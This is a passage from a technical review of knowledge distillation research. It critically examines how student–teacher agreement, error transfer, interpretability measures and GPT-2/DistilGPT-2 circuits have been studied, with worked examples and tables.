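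High agreement between student and teacher on a test set applies only to the inputs in that set. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes images on which the two agree, but give different answers after the image is altered slightly. In other cases they still choose the same answer, but with very different confidence. A student can therefore score well on agreement without inheriting its teacher's resistance to manipulated inputs.

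### Two controls and a test for transfer

Mason-Williams and colleagues ran a much larger study built around controls, first posted in October 2025 and revised in 2026. They trained 4,189 models with nine architectures on seven datasets of images, sound and text (one is an altered copy of another). Most of the experiments were self-distillation, in which the student has the same architecture as the teacher and so has the capacity to match it. The student also started from the same weights that the teacher had before training.

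The independent control started from the same weights but trained only on the true labels, with the examples in a different order. It shows how similar two networks become without distillation. The uniform control described earlier, which the researchers call random control distillation, replaces the teacher's probabilities with equal ones. With ten possible answers and a teacher weight of 0.1, its combined target is 0.91 for the right answer and 0.01 for each of the others. This amounts to label smoothing, a standard form of regularisation, and a separate run of label smoothing gave almost identical results.

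For most combinations of architecture and dataset, the researchers trained three teachers. Each teacher had ten distilled students at each of three teacher weights (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9), ten uniform controls at each weight and ten independent controls. They compared every student and control with the teacher on test data, using four measures:

- Activation distance is the straight-line distance between two models' lists of output probabilities, averaged over the inputs. Despite its name, it doesn't involve hidden layers.
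- Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergence of each model's probabilities from the midpoint between the two.
- Rank disagreement is the share of places in the ranking of answers that the two models fill differently.
- Prediction disagreement is the share of inputs on which their top answers differ, so it is 1 minus top-1 agreement.

These measures give different results for the imaginary student in the first section, which ranked a truck above a dog. At temperature 1, the teacher's probabilities for cat, dog and truck were 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, and the student's were 0.88, 0.002 and 0.12. The activation distance is 0.17, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.07 and the rank disagreement is two thirds. The prediction disagreement is zero, because both models predict "cat".

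The researchers counted transfer as statistically supported only if the distilled students were significantly closer to the teacher than both controls on most of the measures. They used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between matched pairs of runs, and corrected for the number of measures tested. They called the transfer marginal when the differences were significant but tiny.

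For measures based on probabilities, the independent control is usually stricter than the uniform control, because a uniform target flattens a model's outputs and moves them away from those of a confident teacher. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the activation distance was 0.06 for both the distilled students and the independent controls, but 0.85 for uniform controls at the highest weight. So beating a uniform control on this measure is very weak evidence that a student copied its teacher.

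### Results by dataset

The table gives results, in per cent, for the first teacher in each experiment. For uniform controls and distilled students, each figure is the best result from the three teacher weights, which gives both a small advantage over the independent control. In the last three rows, the student was smaller than the teacher.

| Data and student | Agreement, independent | Agreement, uniform | Agreement, distilled | Accuracy, independent | Accuracy, uniform | Accuracy, distilled |
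|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 95.5 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 95.7 | 95.4 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.7 | 81.0 | 84.9 | 60.5 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| TinyImageNet with distorted images, ResNet-50 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 64.0 | 65.7 | 64.4 |
| SpeechCommands, VGGish | 85.6 | 87.5 | 88.6 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| UrbanSound8K, VGGish | 80.8 | 81.3 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.8 | 79.6 |
| TinyShakespeare, Nano-GPT | 75.4 | 75.8 | 81.8 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
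| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.6 | 74.1 | 76.5 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| TinyShakespeare, Pico-GPT | 74.8 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 50.2 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 51.2 | 50.4 |

In the second row, the distilled students agreed with their teacher on 84.9% of test images, but the independent controls, which never received the teacher's outputs, agreed with it on 84.7%. Without the controls, the students' agreement would look like substantial copying. On SpeechCommands, a set of recorded words, distilled students agreed with the teacher 3 points more often than independent controls did. Uniform controls, which also received no information from the teacher, agreed with it nearly 2 points more often than independent controls did, probably because they were more accurate.

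Uniform controls were more accurate than distilled students in six of the nine rows. The widest gap was with an audio transformer on UrbanSound8K, a dataset of city noises. The best uniform controls reached 80.6% accuracy there, compared with 77.2% for distilled students and 77.1% for independent controls. Distillation did better on ImageNet and on TinyShakespeare, where the models predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. It also beat both controls with VGG19, another image network, on distorted TinyImageNet images.

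Mason-Williams and colleagues found more transfer from teachers with a higher loss on their own training data. Among the three SVHN teachers, transfer was greatest from the one with the highest training loss. To test this pattern, they trained TinyImageNet teachers on randomly distorted images, which raised the training loss from 0.0014 to 0.67 and also improved test accuracy. Distilled students agreed with their teacher more than independent controls did, and this gap grew from 0.2 points to 6.0 with the distorted images.

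The temperature helps explain this pattern. These experiments used a temperature of 1, at which a training loss of 0.0014 corresponds to a typical probability of 99.86% for the right answer. The soft targets were almost identical to the labels, so the student could learn very little from them beyond the labels themselves. A higher temperature would have given the wrong answers more weight.

Mason-Williams and colleagues tried temperatures of 2 and 4 only on ImageNet and TinyShakespeare, where transfer was already substantial at 1, and found less transfer. By contrast, Stanton and colleagues found that a temperature of 4 worked well with very confident ResNet-56 teachers. At 1, students of three such networks were no better than students of one. Mason-Williams and colleagues also omit the usual factor of T² from their printed loss, although they refer to it later. If their code omitted it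 too, raising the temperature also weakened the teacher's part of the loss. The low transfer from confident teachers may therefore result more from the chosen temperature than from a general property of distillation.

### More new agreement on the teacher's errors

The most striking claim in the study is that distillation passes on the teacher's errors more than its correct answers. Mason-Williams and colleagues split the test inputs into those that the teacher gets right and those that it gets wrong. They compute the rate of agreement, A, within each group and subtract the control's rate from the student's:

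Δ_correct = A_correct(student) − A_correct(control)

Δ_incorrect = A_incorrect(student) − A_incorrect(control)

They call the transfer symmetric if the two gains are equal, and negative and asymmetric if Δ_incorrect is larger. Suppose a teacher is right on 800 of 1,000 inputs:

| | Teacher right (800 inputs) | Teacher wrong (200 inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Control agrees | 720 (90%) | 60 (30%) |
| Student agrees | 744 (93%) | 84 (42%) |
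| Gain | 3 points | 12 points |

This is negative asymmetric transfer, because agreement rose by 12 percentage points on errors and only 3 on correct answers. Yet the student gained 24 agreements in each group, which closed 30% of the 80 remaining disagreements on correct answers but only 17% of the 140 on errors. The definition compares gains in percentage points, so the gain on errors can count as larger even when the student closed a larger share of the disagreements on correct answers.

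Where the study found clear transfer, the student's agreement with its teacher usually rose much more on errors than on correct answers. For Nano-GPT, the largest gain was about 10 points on errors and just over 2 on correct answers. For TinyImageNet, the gain on errors rose from about 0.2 points to 12 when the teacher trained on distorted images. The asymmetry remained when the student was smaller than the teacher. As the researchers widened a student from 10% to 100% of the teacher's width, agreement on correct answers rose by a factor of 2.4 and agreement on errors by a factor of more than 5. For Pico-GPT, the largest gains shrank as the temperature rose from 1 to 2 to 4, falling from 6.3 to 3.8 to 2.2 points on errors and from 1.9 to 0.9 to 0.1 on correct answers.

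The researchers also tried feature matching with Nano-GPT, using the teacher's fourth or fifth block of layers, and again found more transfer of errors. The small increase for the fourth block is doubtful because the control figures printed for this experiment are identical to those for the smaller Pico-GPT. The increase for the fifth block is large enough to remain when compared with Nano-GPT's own control.

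#### Whether correct answers had room to improve

A control trained on the true labels already gives many correct answers, so its agreement with the teacher on those inputs may be near the maximum. Mason-Williams and colleagues never discuss this ceiling. Their graphs show only the gains, not the underlying rates, but the rates can be bounded using their tables.

Let t and c be the accuracies of the teacher and the control, g their overall agreement and x the share of inputs that both get right. They then give the same wrong answer on g − x of the inputs, and the control alone is right on c − x. Both groups lie within the teacher's errors, so together they can't exceed 1 − t. Rearranging gives:

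x ≥ (t + c + g − 1) / 2

For Nano-GPT, t is 0.573, c is 0.574 and g is 0.754, so x is at least 0.45. The independent control therefore agreed with the teacher on at least 79% of the teacher's correct answers, which left room for a gain of at most 21 points. By the same reasoning, it agreed on at most 71% of the teacher's errors, which left room for at least 29. The same calculation for three other experiments gives:

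| Data and student | Most room on correct answers | Least room on errors |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 2 points | 47 points |
| SpeechCommands, VGGish | 9 points | 56 points |
| TinyImageNet with distorted images, ResNet-50 | 15 points | 27 points |
| TinyShakespeare, Nano-GPT | 21 points | 29 points |

On SVHN, agreement with the teacher's correct answers could rise by at most about 2 points, so any sizeable transfer was bound to look negative (weighted toward errors). SpeechCommands also left much less room for gains on correct answers than on errors. The other two experiments left more room on correct answers, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether distillation favoured errors. If the Nano-GPT control agreed with 90% of the teacher's correct answers, it agreed with about 56% of the teacher's errors, and distillation closed a little over a fifth of the remaining gap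 in both groups. If it agreed with only 79% of the correct answers, distillation closed about 10% of that gap and 35% of the gap on errors. Only the second case would show a real preference for errors. Publishing the separate agreement rates for correct answers and errors, which the researchers presumably have, would settle this.

They do offer a mechanism. With a teacher weight of a and a temperature of 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit for answer k is:

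(1 − a)(student's p_k − label_k) + a(student's p_k − teacher's p_k)

For a wrong answer, the label is 0, so the gradient is the student's probability minus *a* times the teacher's. In the cat example with *a* = 0.9, training pushes the student's probability of "dog" towards 0.9 × 0.12, or about 0.11, while the label alone would push it towards zero. The student therefore learns to give some probability to the same wrong answers as its teacher.

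But the same formula also pulls the student towards the teacher's probability for the right answer, so it does not favour errors. The asymmetry arises because students and controls both learn the correct answers from the labels, while the teacher's particular errors are available only from the teacher. This explanation also fits the ceiling objection well.

In the language experiments, an "error" could also be a reasonable guess. A text can continue in several ways, but a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the character Shakespeare used, so a student could be marked wrong for copying a sensible guess from its teacher. For Nano-GPT, most of the added agreement with the teacher was on errors counted this way, by number as well as by rate, yet distilled students were more accurate than both controls.

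A test of one planted error gives clearer evidence. The researchers changed every "the" to "tha" in a Nano-GPT teacher's training text, then compared how often different models completed "th" with "a" or "e".

| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Independent control | 106 | 665 |
| Distilled, teacher weight 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Distilled, teacher weight 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
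| Distilled, teacher weight 0.9 | 436 | 344 |

The controls' 106 completions presumably come from words such as "that" and "than". At the highest weight, the students had almost completely adopted the teacher's habit, and students of the two other teachers showed the same pattern. At the lowest weight, there was no detectable effect. This shows that a student can pick up a specific fault from its teacher, but not that errors transfer better than correct answers. The experimenters could find the fault because they knew what to look for.

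### Whether the gains come from transfer or regularisation

Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation works mainly as a data-dependent regulariser, and that the transfer from teacher to student is inconsistent and skewed towards errors. The rival view is that students improve because they gain real knowledge from the teacher.

The best evidence for regularisation is that uniform controls, whose targets contained nothing from a teacher, often improved more than distilled students. In the city-noise experiment, the uniform controls gained 3.5 points over the independent controls, while distillation gained 0.1. Some students also beat teachers of the same architecture, which supports the same explanation. On CIFAR-100, this advantage shrank as Stanton and colleagues raised fidelity. Their paper describes no experiment with randomly initialised teachers, although Mason-Williams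 and colleagues credit it with showing gains from them.

Training on a uniform target can also improve a student, but that doesn't show that a distilled student improved for the same reason. On ImageNet, distillation raised accuracy by 2.3 points over the independent controls, while the best uniform target raised it by only 0.4. Smoothing of that kind can't easily explain the other 1.9 points.

The clearest evidence for transfer comes from behaviour that a student could not have learned from labels. Hinton and colleagues' student recognised threes without having trained on any, which a uniform target could not have taught it. The students that wrote "tha" had also learned something specific to their teacher. Stanton and colleagues found that fidelity and accuracy tended to rise together when the teacher was an ensemble much more accurate than a single network. The most faithful student was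 not always the most accurate, but it was always the best calibrated, meaning that its confidence best matched how often it was right.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses small datasets to compare self-distilled students with students trained on the same amount of labelled data. Self-distilled students with larger gains in agreement with the teacher over this baseline also tended to have larger gains in accuracy, though agreement never reached 100%. The paper suggests that matching the teacher may drive the improvement. But higher accuracy could also increase agreement, because a student that becomes more accurate for any reason will usually agree more with a competent teacher, as the three unrelated models showed. A control distilled from a different teacher would help to separate these explanations.

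Results for language models give less support for a link between copying and performance. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation made students' reasoning more like their teachers' than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the correlation between this likeness and the students' performance was weak and not statistically significant. The study measured likeness by word overlap and sentence-embedding similarity. Two models can reach the same correct answer in different words, so these measures may miss some of what the student learned.

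The two accounts are compatible, and different experimental results support each one. Regularisation can explain many of the modest accuracy gains, especially when a confident teacher's targets barely differ from the labels, but it can't explain why a student recognises a digit it has never seen or adopts a planted misspelling. Mason-Williams and colleagues recommend reporting agreement alongside accuracy, with separate figures for inputs the teacher gets right and inputs it gets wrong. Those reports would be much easier to interpret if they also gave the underlying rates for the student and each control.

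## Heatmaps, concept counts and other measures of transferred knowledge

Two networks can agree on every label and still rely on different features. One may recognise a cat by its face and the other by its fur. Since 2020, several research groups have tried to measure what students learn from their teachers beyond the labels. Each group built its own measure, so the results are hard to compare, and some appear to contradict one another.

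### Counting the concepts a network uses

An early attempt, from 2020, came from Cheng, Rao and colleagues, in *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*. They reasoned that a network keeps information about the parts of an image it uses and discards the rest. Their method lays a grid over the image and adds random noise to each cell, as much as possible while the activations of a chosen layer stay close to their original values. A cell that tolerates little noise, such as one on a bird's head, must matter to that layer. If σ_i is the noise level in cell i, the information discarded there is:

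H_i = log σ_i + ½ log(2πe)

A cell counts as a "visual concept" if its H_i is below the background average by more than a threshold (0.2 for most of the networks). The second term of H_i is the same for every cell, so a threshold of 0.2 picks out cells that tolerate less than about 82% (e^−0.2) of the noise that a typical background cell tolerates. A concept in this sense is only a patch of the image, so a head that covers three cells counts as three concepts.

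Cheng and colleagues trained students to match their teachers' activations in one of the last layers, then compared them with baselines of the same architecture trained on the labels alone. They used seven architectures and pictures of birds, mammals and everyday objects. The students usually had more concepts on the object than the baselines did, and often fewer in the background. But for ResNet-152, the deepest network, the baseline had slightly more concepts on the object in all three layers examined on bird pictures.

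The comparison was also uneven because, in the main experiments, the teachers had first trained on ImageNet, while the baselines started from random weights. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained the teachers from scratch as well. The table shows the average number of concepts on the bird for VGG-16.

| Layer | Baseline | Student of a teacher trained from scratch | Student of a pretrained teacher |
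|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22.5 | 29.6 | 43.8 |
| Second | 23.3 | 32.9 | 36.8 |
| Third | 23.3 | 29.8 | 32.3 |

Distillation raised the concept count even without pretraining, but in the first layer two thirds of the gain depended on the teacher's extra data. That part reached the student through the teacher, so it is a kind of transfer, but it doesn't show that distillation beats training on labels when both networks have access to the same images. The count also doesn't show whether the student relies on the same patches as its teacher.

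*On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure from an existing method called network dissection. Each unit in a convolutional layer, which scans an image for local patterns, produces a map of where it responds. The method keeps the strongest 0.5% of the unit's responses and compares them with regions that people have labelled with concepts such as "dog" or "striped". The unit counts as a concept detector if the overlap is more than 5% of the total area the two regions cover. This is a low threshold, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass it if they share 10 pixels.

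Han and colleagues counted the detectors in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet in three ways. The figures are averages over three networks, so the columns don't always add up exactly.

| Type of concept | Labels only | Label smoothing | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 146 | 107 | 155 |
| Scene | 41 | 45 | 74 |
| Part | 22 | 11 | 15 |
| Material | 6 | 4 | 2 |
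| Texture | 60 | 51 | 65 |
| Colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 275 | 219 | 312 |

Label smoothing, which softens the targets without a teacher, raised accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1% but lowered the number of detectors. Softer targets alone therefore can't explain why the distilled networks had more detectors.

Han and colleagues think the student benefits from the teacher's information about which classes are alike. When a teacher gives other dog breeds some probability for a picture of a collie, the student can learn what dogs have in common, and its units may then respond to the whole dog. As evidence, they measured entropy, or how widely the networks spread their probabilities among related classes. It was 2.904 for distilled networks and 2.899 for ordinary ones, a difference too small to give this explanation much support.

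Han and colleagues also describe the distilled networks as more centred on objects, but their table gives only modest support for this. The net gain of 37 detectors consisted of 33 more scene detectors and 9 more object detectors, minus a combined loss of 5 among the other types. They attribute the extra scene detectors to the students' responses covering a wider area, including some of the background.

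### Likeness to the teacher

A student could gain concepts under either count without becoming any more like its teacher. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) tested for likeness directly. They checked whether distilled students shared properties a teacher might have more than independent students, which had the same architecture but no teacher. Two of their three distillation methods matched output probabilities and features from a middle layer, respectively. The third, a contrastive method, brought the two networks' late features together for the same image and pushed them apart for different images.

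One test used Grad-CAM, a method that draws a coarse heatmap of the image regions that most affect a network's score for a given class. The researchers counted how often, across 5,000 ImageNet pictures, the teacher's heatmap was closer to the distilled student's than to the independent student's. A comparison of two independent students gave about 50%, as expected by chance. All three kinds of distillation scored higher, with feature matching showing the smallest increase. The test doesn't measure whether the highlighted regions contain the object, so a student can score well by copying a teacher that relies on the wrong part of the picture.

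Another test used adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Ojha and colleagues designed the alterations using the teacher's gradients. Images that fooled a ResNet-50 teacher also fooled an independent ResNet-18 44.2% of the time and distilled ones 48 to 52% of the time. To check that distillation had not simply made students easier to fool, the researchers attacked another set of students with images designed against an unrelated network. Those images fooled distilled and independent students about equally often. When the teacher was a transformer, an architecture very different from the student's, distillation didn't increase the fooling rate.

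The higher fooling rate did not depend on higher accuracy. In a further experiment, the researchers picked settings under which distilled students were no more accurate than the independent student, and the teacher's adversarial images still fooled the distilled students more often.

The clearest result concerns colour. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on pictures with randomly changed colours, so that it learned to ignore such changes, and trained the students on normal pictures only. They then recoloured 50,000 test pictures and counted how often each network gave the same answer before and after.

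| Network | Same answer after recolouring |
|---|---|
| Teacher trained on recoloured pictures | 92.5% |
| Independent student | 71.3% |
| Student matching the teacher's probabilities | 82.1% |
| Student trained with the contrastive method | 79.5% |

Students scored considerably lower when their teacher had not trained on recoloured pictures. Random soft labels made without a teacher raised the score only marginally. These controls make it hard to explain the gain by regularisation and link it to something that particular teacher had learned.

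Ojha and colleagues use a simple linear model to explain why a student could learn how its teacher treats recoloured pictures without training on any. Suppose a classifier computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The labels of three points give only the sign of each score, and many lines separate the same points. The teacher's exact scores give three equations, which determine w₁, w₂ and b as long as the points don't lie on one line. A student that learns these values has the teacher's whole boundary, so it agrees with the teacher on every input.

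This is only an analogy for a deep network, which has far more freedom, but the researchers found a similar effect with handwritten digits. They trained a teacher on grey digits, coloured digits and digits with photo backgrounds, then distilled it into a student using only the grey ones. On coloured digits, the similarity between the student's decision boundary and the teacher's was 0.67, compared with 0.42 for a student trained independently.

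Adhane and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2024 and tried to isolate what a distilled student has that an undistilled "base model" of the same architecture lacks. Their tool, UniCAM, records the distances between feature vectors in one layer of each network. It centres the two tables of distances, P_s for the student and P_b for the base model, and removes the part of the student's table that the base model's can account for:

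Unique part = P_s − (⟨P_s, P_b⟩ / ⟨P_b, P_b⟩) × P_b

The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. A method similar to Grad-CAM turns what remains into a heatmap. The researchers call the student's unique part "distilled features" and the base model's unique part "residual features", meaning those the student has ignored. In their examples, the distilled features cover the animal or the diseased part of a leaf, and the residual features tend to cover the background.

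These names are accurate only if anything unique to the student came from its teacher. But two networks trained separately on the same labels also differ, and Adhane and colleagues don't measure that difference by subtracting one base model from another. The problem is most serious in their main experiment, where the teacher and student are both ResNet-50 and the teacher is also the base model. The "distilled features" are then the features that the student does *not* share with its teacher. The heatmaps therefore can't show what the student learned from its teacher, though they may well show a better use of the image.

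Adhane and colleagues also measure how strongly a network's features correlate with a numerical representation of the correct label's meaning, using a relevance score with a maximum of 1. For pictures of cats and dogs, the last layer scored 0.086 in a student trained to match the teacher's outputs and 0.014 in the base model. When they distilled ResNet-101 directly into the much smaller ResNet-18, the last-layer score was 0.0052, below the base model's 0.0063. With ResNet-50 as an intermediate teacher, it rose to 0.0082. This fits the idea that a large gap in size hinders distillation, though all these scores are close to zero.

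### Shared features and word interactions

Two studies from the summer of 2026 combine a count with a comparison to the teacher. For *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) trained 20 ResNet-152 teachers, 20 ResNet-18 students and 20 ResNet-18 baselines on CIFAR-100. They took each network's activations just before the output and extracted the 50 directions along which these varied most. They then grouped directions from different networks that rose and fell together across images, and treated each group as one feature. This gave them a common list of features for all 60 networks and a record of which network used which feature on which image.

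Students shared 170 features with the teachers, while baselines shared 96. Since the baselines had the same architecture as the students, this is fairly direct evidence that distillation moved the students' features towards the teachers'. The evidence would be stronger with a label-smoothing control, which could show how much of the movement needed a teacher.

Kang and Kim also report that students used about 60 features per image, close to the teachers' 59, while baselines used about 71. They conclude that a distilled network relies on a smaller set of more reusable features. But they counted a feature for an image if any of the 20 networks in the group used it, which is why the count can exceed the 50 directions taken from each network. The baselines' higher count could therefore mean that they differed more from one another, rather than that each used more features. Separate counts for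 each network would distinguish the two explanations.

In their next experiment, Kang and Kim removed the teacher and used the network's own record of which classes it confused as soft targets. Networks trained this way also used fewer features per image than baselines, so a drop in the number of features is poor evidence that something passed from one network to another.

For language models, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, measure interactions between words. In one of their examples, a model has to complete a sentence explaining the phrase "green hand", and the correct answer is "beginner". Neither word suggests that answer alone. The researchers mask different sets of words and record a score v, which rises with the probability the model gives to the correct answer. For two words, the interaction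 is:

I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

If the four scores were 0.5, −2.5, −2.8 and −3, the interaction would be 0.5 + 2.5 + 2.8 − 3 = 2.8. Larger sets of words use the same alternating signs, and ten words have 1,023 possible interactions. Whichever words are masked, the model's score equals the score with every word masked plus the sum of the interactions among the unmasked words. Wang and colleagues present this as a theoretical foundation for treating interactions as the model's inference patterns. However, the identity holds for any function of masked inputs, so it doesn't show that the model computes its answer by adding interactions. Interactions are also calculated from outputs alone, so they don't identify the circuits that produce those outputs.

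In tests of six distillation methods on models from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families, a few of the distilled models' interactions were strong and most were near zero. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a useful control, didn't produce this pattern as strongly.

They also compared the strongest 10% of interactions in each student with the strongest 10% in its teacher. Two random selections would overlap by 10%.

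| Student | Overlap before distillation | Range after distillation, six methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | 19.8% | 23.1–27.0% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 22.0% | 21.5–26.5% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 21.4% | 21.6–31.6% |

Students tended to keep more of the teacher's strongest interactions while having fewer strong ones overall. The overlap mostly rose by a few points, though one method slightly lowered it for OPT. These changes are measured against the student before any further training, not against the fine-tuned control, so some of the gain may come from learning the task, since the teacher and student score the same correct answers.

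Wang and colleagues then penalized interactions involving many words. A mild penalty usually improved the students. A heavier one further reduced the number of strong complex interactions, but the students performed worse and their overlap with the teacher fell. The reduction in complex interactions therefore can't fully explain why distillation works.

Cheng's and Han's groups found more concepts after distillation, while Kang and Kim found fewer features and Wang and colleagues found fewer strong interactions. These findings don't conflict, because the studies counted different things: image patches, units that respond to dogs, directions shared by several networks, and combinations of words. These counts need not rise or fall together.

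### Whether distillation improves localisation

Two other results are harder to reconcile. Han and colleagues conclude that distillation makes networks more interpretable, but Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, report that giving the teacher a large weight makes a student worse at locating objects. They distilled ResNet-152 into ResNet-34 on ImageNet and compared the student's heatmaps with outlines people had drawn around objects in another set of photographs.

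They used Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, a finer version that also shows individual pixels. For each method, they computed the share of the heat that falls inside the object's outline. They also selected the hottest pixels, as many as the object contains, and computed the share of those inside the outline. Two measures for each of two methods gave four scores. The changes below are relative to the undistilled ResNet-34.

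- With a teacher weight of 0.1 and a temperature of 4, accuracy rose by 1.0% and the share of Grad-CAM heat on the object by 4.0%.
- With a weight of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, that share rose by 5.9%.
- With a weight of 0.5 and a temperature of 4 or 10, accuracy hardly changed, but the localisation scores fell by between 4.7% and 15.9%.
- With a weight of 0.9 and a temperature of 4, accuracy fell by 2.3% and all four scores fell, one of them by 26.8%.

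Every setting reduced the share of Guided Grad-CAM heat on the object, by about 8% even in the best case. At a teacher weight of 0.5, raising the temperature from 1 to 4 turned a 5.9% gain in Grad-CAM heat on the object into a loss of at least 4.7%. The results therefore only weakly support Czufarow and Babin's conclusion that the teacher's weight matters much more than the temperature.

The study also has weaknesses that affect any comparison with Han and colleagues. The student started from pretrained weights and trained for 15 more passes through the data, but the paper describes no control that trained for as long on labels alone, so some of the change may come from the extra training. The absolute scores are also low, with less than 10% of Grad-CAM heat on the object. An evenly spread heatmap would score the share of the picture that the object covers, so these figures are hard to judge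 without knowing that share.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies measure different things. Han and colleagues mainly count units that respond to any labelled concept, including scenes. Czufarow and Babin measure how much of one heatmap falls on one object. If a student network's responses spread from a dog to the grass around it, the number of scene detectors can rise while the share of heat on the dog falls. Han and colleagues describe such spread in their student networks, so both results could be true of the same network.

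The studies also differed in how well the training worked. Han and colleagues' distilled networks were more accurate than their ordinary ones. Czufarow and Babin's student became a worse classifier at a weight of 0.9, so it isn't surprising that its heatmaps also got worse. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy improved, and so did some of the localisation scores.

The findings still partly conflict. Han and colleagues also tested localisation on artificial images in which they knew exactly which pixels distinguished the classes, and distillation raised precision from 0.30 to 0.35 and recall from 0.50 to 0.58. Different settings don't fully explain the conflict either. Han and colleagues used a weight of 0.5 and a temperature of 4 when they added output matching to feature matching, and the number of detectors rose. Czufarow and Babin used the same weight and temperature without feature matching and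 found worse localisation.

The two groups' results also differ on temperature. Han and colleagues found more detectors at higher temperatures when the teacher had trained with label smoothing, and took this as support for their explanation based on class similarity. Czufarow and Babin got better localisation at a temperature of 1. So the disagreement is more about whether information on similar classes helps a network locate objects than about whether distillation improves "interpretability", which the two groups define differently. Applying both measures to the same networks could settle it, if the networks were trained equally long from the same starting parameters, with several values for the weight given to the teacher, including zero.

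### What a common yardstick would need

Researchers in this field have often worked without reference to one another. Czufarow and Babin write that no comparable body of work connects distillation with the evaluation of where networks look, although Ojha, Han and Adhane's groups had all compared heatmaps of distilled and undistilled networks. A common measure would first need a shared definition of transferred knowledge. A workable definition is a property that the teacher has, that comparable undistilled students lack, and that the student gains by distillation. Under this definition, a student's better heatmap counts as transferred knowledge only if the teacher's heatmap is better in the same way. A teacher's mistake or unwanted bias could also qualify. Ojha and colleagues trained a student on a balanced set of faces and distilled it from a teacher that classified one racial group less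 accurately. The student improved overall, but less for that group.

Every comparison also needs a control student, trained for as long as the distilled one but without a teacher. Wang and colleagues had a fine-tuned model that could have served as this control, but they left it out of their comparison of students with teachers. Several such controls would also show how much two undistilled networks differ by chance.

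Finally, researchers should test the measure on a transfer they have set up themselves. They could train two teachers that differ in one known property, distil each into several students, and check whether the measure separates the two groups of students. The colour experiment by Ojha and colleagues comes close to this, as does the planted misspelling "tha" described in the previous section. Ojha and colleagues also trained a teacher on pictures with the textures of random paintings, which made it rely on shapes. Students that matched its outputs relied more on shapes too, and the effect grew with the weight of the distillation loss. A good measure should track the strength of the transfer and show no difference when the two teachers are alike. The concept counts might well fail with the colour-trained teacher, because a student can learn to ignore colour while relying on the same patches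 of the image, but that failure would show which kinds of transfer a concept count can miss.

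## GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2: comparing internal circuits

The measures in the previous section compare features, heatmaps or outputs, but they don't show how a network gets from its features to an answer. Two studies tried to trace this process in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and DistilGPT-2, a student with half as many layers. Anyone can download the weights of both models, so researchers can record, replace or delete any activation in either.

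Both models are transformers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. A circuit is a set of these components that together perform an identifiable computation. L9H1 means head 1 in layer 9. Layers and heads are numbered from 0, so GPT-2 small has layers 0 to 11 and DistilGPT-2 has layers 0 to 5.

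### What the student started with

Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models, trained DistilGPT-2 in 2019 with GPT-2 small as the teacher, on an open reproduction of the teacher's training text. The student has 82 million parameters to the teacher's 124 million and runs about twice as fast. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, the student had a perplexity of 21.1 and the teacher had 16.3 (lower is better).

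The model's documentation, Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2*, describes the training procedure as similar to that of DistilBERT, another of the company's students, but does not give the starting weights. In Hugging Face's *Distil*, the notes to the training code, the developers write that they started DistilBERT from a few of its teacher's own layers. Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues (2021), in *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models*, identify these as layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. If DistilGPT-2 started the same way, its layers came from these layers of GPT-2:

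| Student layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

The student's L4H1 would then have been an exact copy of the teacher's L9H1 before distillation began, and any later similarity between the two could be left over from the copying. Such similarity can survive distillation, as it did in *Knowledge distillation for fast and accurate DNA sequence correction* (2022), where a student started with copies of four of its teacher's layers. After distillation, three of the student's layers still corresponded to the teacher layers they were copied from, and the fourth corresponded about equally to its original and to a later layer.

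A model can also get much of DistilGPT-2's ability from copied layers and ordinary training. Li and colleagues copied every second layer of GPT-2 into a six-layer model and trained it on text without a teacher. Before fine-tuning, its perplexity on the Wikipedia articles was 45.19, compared with 45.26 for DistilGPT-2. After fine-tuning, DistilGPT-2 did better, with a perplexity of 21.13 compared with 22.61. Such a model would be a good control student for a study of circuits, but neither of the two studies used one.

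### Three tools for comparing internals

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a score for how alike two sets of activations are. The investigator feeds the same texts to both models and records one layer's activations in each. For each model, a table then gives the similarity between every pair of texts, computed from that layer's activations. After centring the two tables, K and L, the investigator compares them:

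CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ × ⟨L, L⟩)

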